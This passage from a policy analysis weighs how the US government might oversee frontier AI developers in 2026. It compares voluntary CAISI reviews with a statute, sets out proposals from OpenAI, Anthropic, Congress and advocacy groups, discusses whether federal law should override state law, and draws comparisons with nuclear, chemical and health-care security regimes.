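A company may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend starting with voluntary reviews at CAISI, partly because they think this is the government's best chance of staying on cooperative terms with developers. The export controls of June 2026 weakened this argument, because a company now has to consider what other departments might do with its information. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they learn about and miss what developers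 conceal.

A law could require companies to report dangerous abilities in their models and protect those that report promptly, but companies might still disclose less than they would in a friendly conversation. If the law requires them to report only confirmed abilities, they have a reason not to investigate a suspicion.

A Semafor columnist argues in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that companies know far more about AI safety than the government does. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that neither the government nor outside evaluators are ready for large-scale testing of models before release. If Congress required a test for every model tomorrow, there might be long queues or superficial tests.

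This is a good reason to introduce a duty gradually, but not to go without a statute, because CAISI needs Congress to give it money and hiring powers. A House draft of June 2026 would have given it $300 million over three years, which is about ten times its current annual budget for each of those years.

Ball argues that winning the AI race with China depends on spreading frontier models quickly through the economy, which slow approvals would prevent. Rosen and Covino put China's AI ecosystem roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. A 30-day review would use up about an eighth of that lead, and less if developers kept working on their next model during the review. A review without a time limit could use up all of it. The race is therefore a strong argument for a deadline, which a voluntary scheme, unlike a statute, cannot guarantee. The lack of a statute also didn't prevent delays,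 since the government's export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

### Arguments for a statute

The June episode is also the best argument for treating companies equally. Within two weeks, Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request, and neither could look up the standard it had to meet. A statute would apply one threshold to both. But a statute that exempted small companies could create new inequalities. Several proposals cover only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with a dangerous model would escape most of the duties.

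Public criteria would let a developer know in advance whether the rules apply to it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before release, but wants published thresholds and fixed time limits. She points to export controls, where the government published thresholds such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish a simple screening test and keep the harder hacking tasks secret. A hacking threshold would need revising more often than a key length, because a model's score depends on the tools and tokens it gets.

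The Cato Institute is most concerned that the executive can restrict a model without a specific statute, fixed criteria, published reasons or a way to appeal. It warns that a president could use this power to punish a company as "too woke". Cato goes too far in arguing that companies cannot turn to the courts, since Anthropic has already persuaded a judge to strike down one of the supply-chain designations against it. But export-control decisions are much harder to challenge. A statute could require officials to give written reasons and let the company respond within days. In an emergency, it could let officials restrict the model first and hold the hearing afterwards.

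A statute would also cover companies that decline to cooperate. Americans for Responsible Innovation praises Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview but notes that little would force the next developer to do the same. The group mentions an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that its own "High" rating for the model required. The dispute is unresolved, partly because OpenAI interprets its own framework. Most large US developers already accept government tests, so requiring them would mainly affect newcomers and companies that later change their minds. The requirement could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights abroad.

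Whether a statute would restrain the executive depends on what Congress puts in it. If Congress added a review but left the export-control powers as they are, officials would gain a second tool without losing the first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if civilian agencies lack the capacity to respond, intelligence agencies or the military will take over and test models in secret, with few ways for outsiders to object. Ball opposes putting developers under government control because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and he doubts that a government-run project could employ them.

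### Contract conditions, mandatory tests and shutdown orders

The government could use federal contracts to put pressure on developers without waiting for Congress. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged it to test large developers' new models for hacking and weapons risks and to deny contracts to companies that fail, according to CNA. The group also wants Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

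Mitch and colleagues rate a similar scheme as medium for both security and compliance, since it would bind only companies that want federal contracts. They warn that very strict terms could drive companies out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can use contracts to demand fewer restrictions on a model, so the government would need to limit the contract conditions to safety.

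OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, once it has enough staff and expertise, evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would protect companies from indefinite reviews, but Congress could make the evaluation requirement meaningless by giving CAISI too little money to finish on time.

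OpenAI also wants annual independent audits and a ban on unevaluated frontier models in government systems. Its proposed incident-reporting duty covers only "deployed models", so it might not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack the following month, which OpenAI used only internally. The blueprint does separately propose regular outside assessments of powerful models in internal use.

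In October, after the attack, OpenAI published a second blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which is about hacking. It calls on governments to require developers, the services that host models, the businesses that build on them and their users to secure the systems they control. The duty on hosts is a useful addition, because US law can apply to an American company that runs a Chinese open-weight model even when it cannot apply to the developer. The duty on users is harder to defend for a small hospital, which may lack the staff to comply. OpenAI argues that defenders have only a limited time to benefit from advanced AI before strong attack tools become widely available.

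Anthropic would give the government more power than OpenAI would. In June it proposed that officials be able to block or discourage the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Outside experts would review the company's own assessment and could say publicly whether they agreed. Within days, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without any such process.

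Both companies would gain if a law required their competitors to do work that the two already do. This is a reason to check the details of their proposals, especially who would do the auditing, but not to reject them. Ball wants a network of private organisations to verify companies' claims, and names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples. Brundage (2026), who works at that institute, argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The institute could benefit from a law requiring audits, though the problem he describes is real.

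Some members of Congress want the government to be able to intervene after a model is released. The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down, suspend or slow a model that the government considers an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to keep the technical ability to do so, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The bill would give officials a clearer legal basis than they had in June, but Cato's objections would still apply unless it also set criteria and a route of appeal. A developer also could not switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

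| Proposal | Who would be covered | Main duty | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI | Pass a security review before release | Loss of eligibility for federal contracts |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The most capable models | Undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release and publish the findings | No block on release, but penalties for breaking reporting and safety duties |
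| Anthropic, June 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, with outside review | Officials can block the model, and fines rise with revenue and repeated violations |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
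| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Major AI companies' most advanced models | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Officials can order a shutdown |

### Whether federal law should override state law

The House draft in the table comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Because its fines are daily, a single violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the audits and the draft's limits on state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

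Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. In the summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It went to a different committee.

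Section 9(b) of that bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive. For example, if federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a developer would still have to meet Illinois's 72-hour deadline under a federal minimum, but could ignore it if federal law overrode state law completely.

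Technology companies mostly want one set of rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, adds that small businesses would face especially heavy costs. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on his assumptions.

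The patchwork argument applies more strongly to AI law in general than to frontier safety law. States enacted 131 AI bills on many subjects in 2025, by CCIA's count. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a large developer can usually comply with all three by following the strictest rule.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes blocking state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to copy the strongest state protections. Anthropic has asked Congress not to override state laws without a robust federal framework. Once such a framework exists, OpenAI would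 have it override state laws on the same frontier risks.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to achieve part of what the moratorium was meant to do through Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's later draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework calls for NIST to write federal safety standards and for independent audits before release.

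Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan may go ahead with her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced. The Democrats' majorities, 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a statute will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

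### What other industries did

Mitch and colleagues studied security regimes in several industries, including nuclear, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies or industry groups had set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The study identifies four elements of a successful regime: a body with authority, money and expertise; security requirements; a way to check compliance; and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

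The three industries turn expectations into duties in different ways. A nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tests the plant's guards with mock attacks. In the chemical industry, the Department of Homeland Security sorted high-risk sites into tiers, approved their security plans and inspected them. Hospitals must protect electronic patient records under federal law, but they have some freedom to choose measures that suit their size and risks. A statute can also be temporary. Congress let the department's authority over chemical sites lapse in July 2023, and the inspections stopped.

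US policy on frontier AI has parts of all four elements, but they aren't connected. CAISI has expertise but little money and no statutory basis. NIST publishes recommendations, while auditors hired under the White House accord will check the companies' own controls. The Commerce Department's sanctions are tied to neither the recommendations nor the audits. The strictest option in the RAND study, which would need legislation, is a new institute in the Commerce Department that would set security standards, inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend operations if necessary.

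The comparison with chemical plants works best for the theft of model weights, because developers also have to keep intruders away from something dangerous. Even there, regulators need a standard to enforce. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from an existing NIST catalogue, that companies could introduce within six to 12 months. A law based on these controls would still leave the weights exposed to theft by the most capable states.

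The comparison with nuclear security is much weaker for misuse by customers. A nuclear operator does not let millions of strangers use its reactor, so its rules offer little guidance on how many dangerous requests a classifier should catch or who should get trusted access. Reactors also change slowly, while a developer may replace its best model several times a year. AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, because inspectors would have only a handful of frontier developers to visit, compared with thousands of chemical plants and hospitals.
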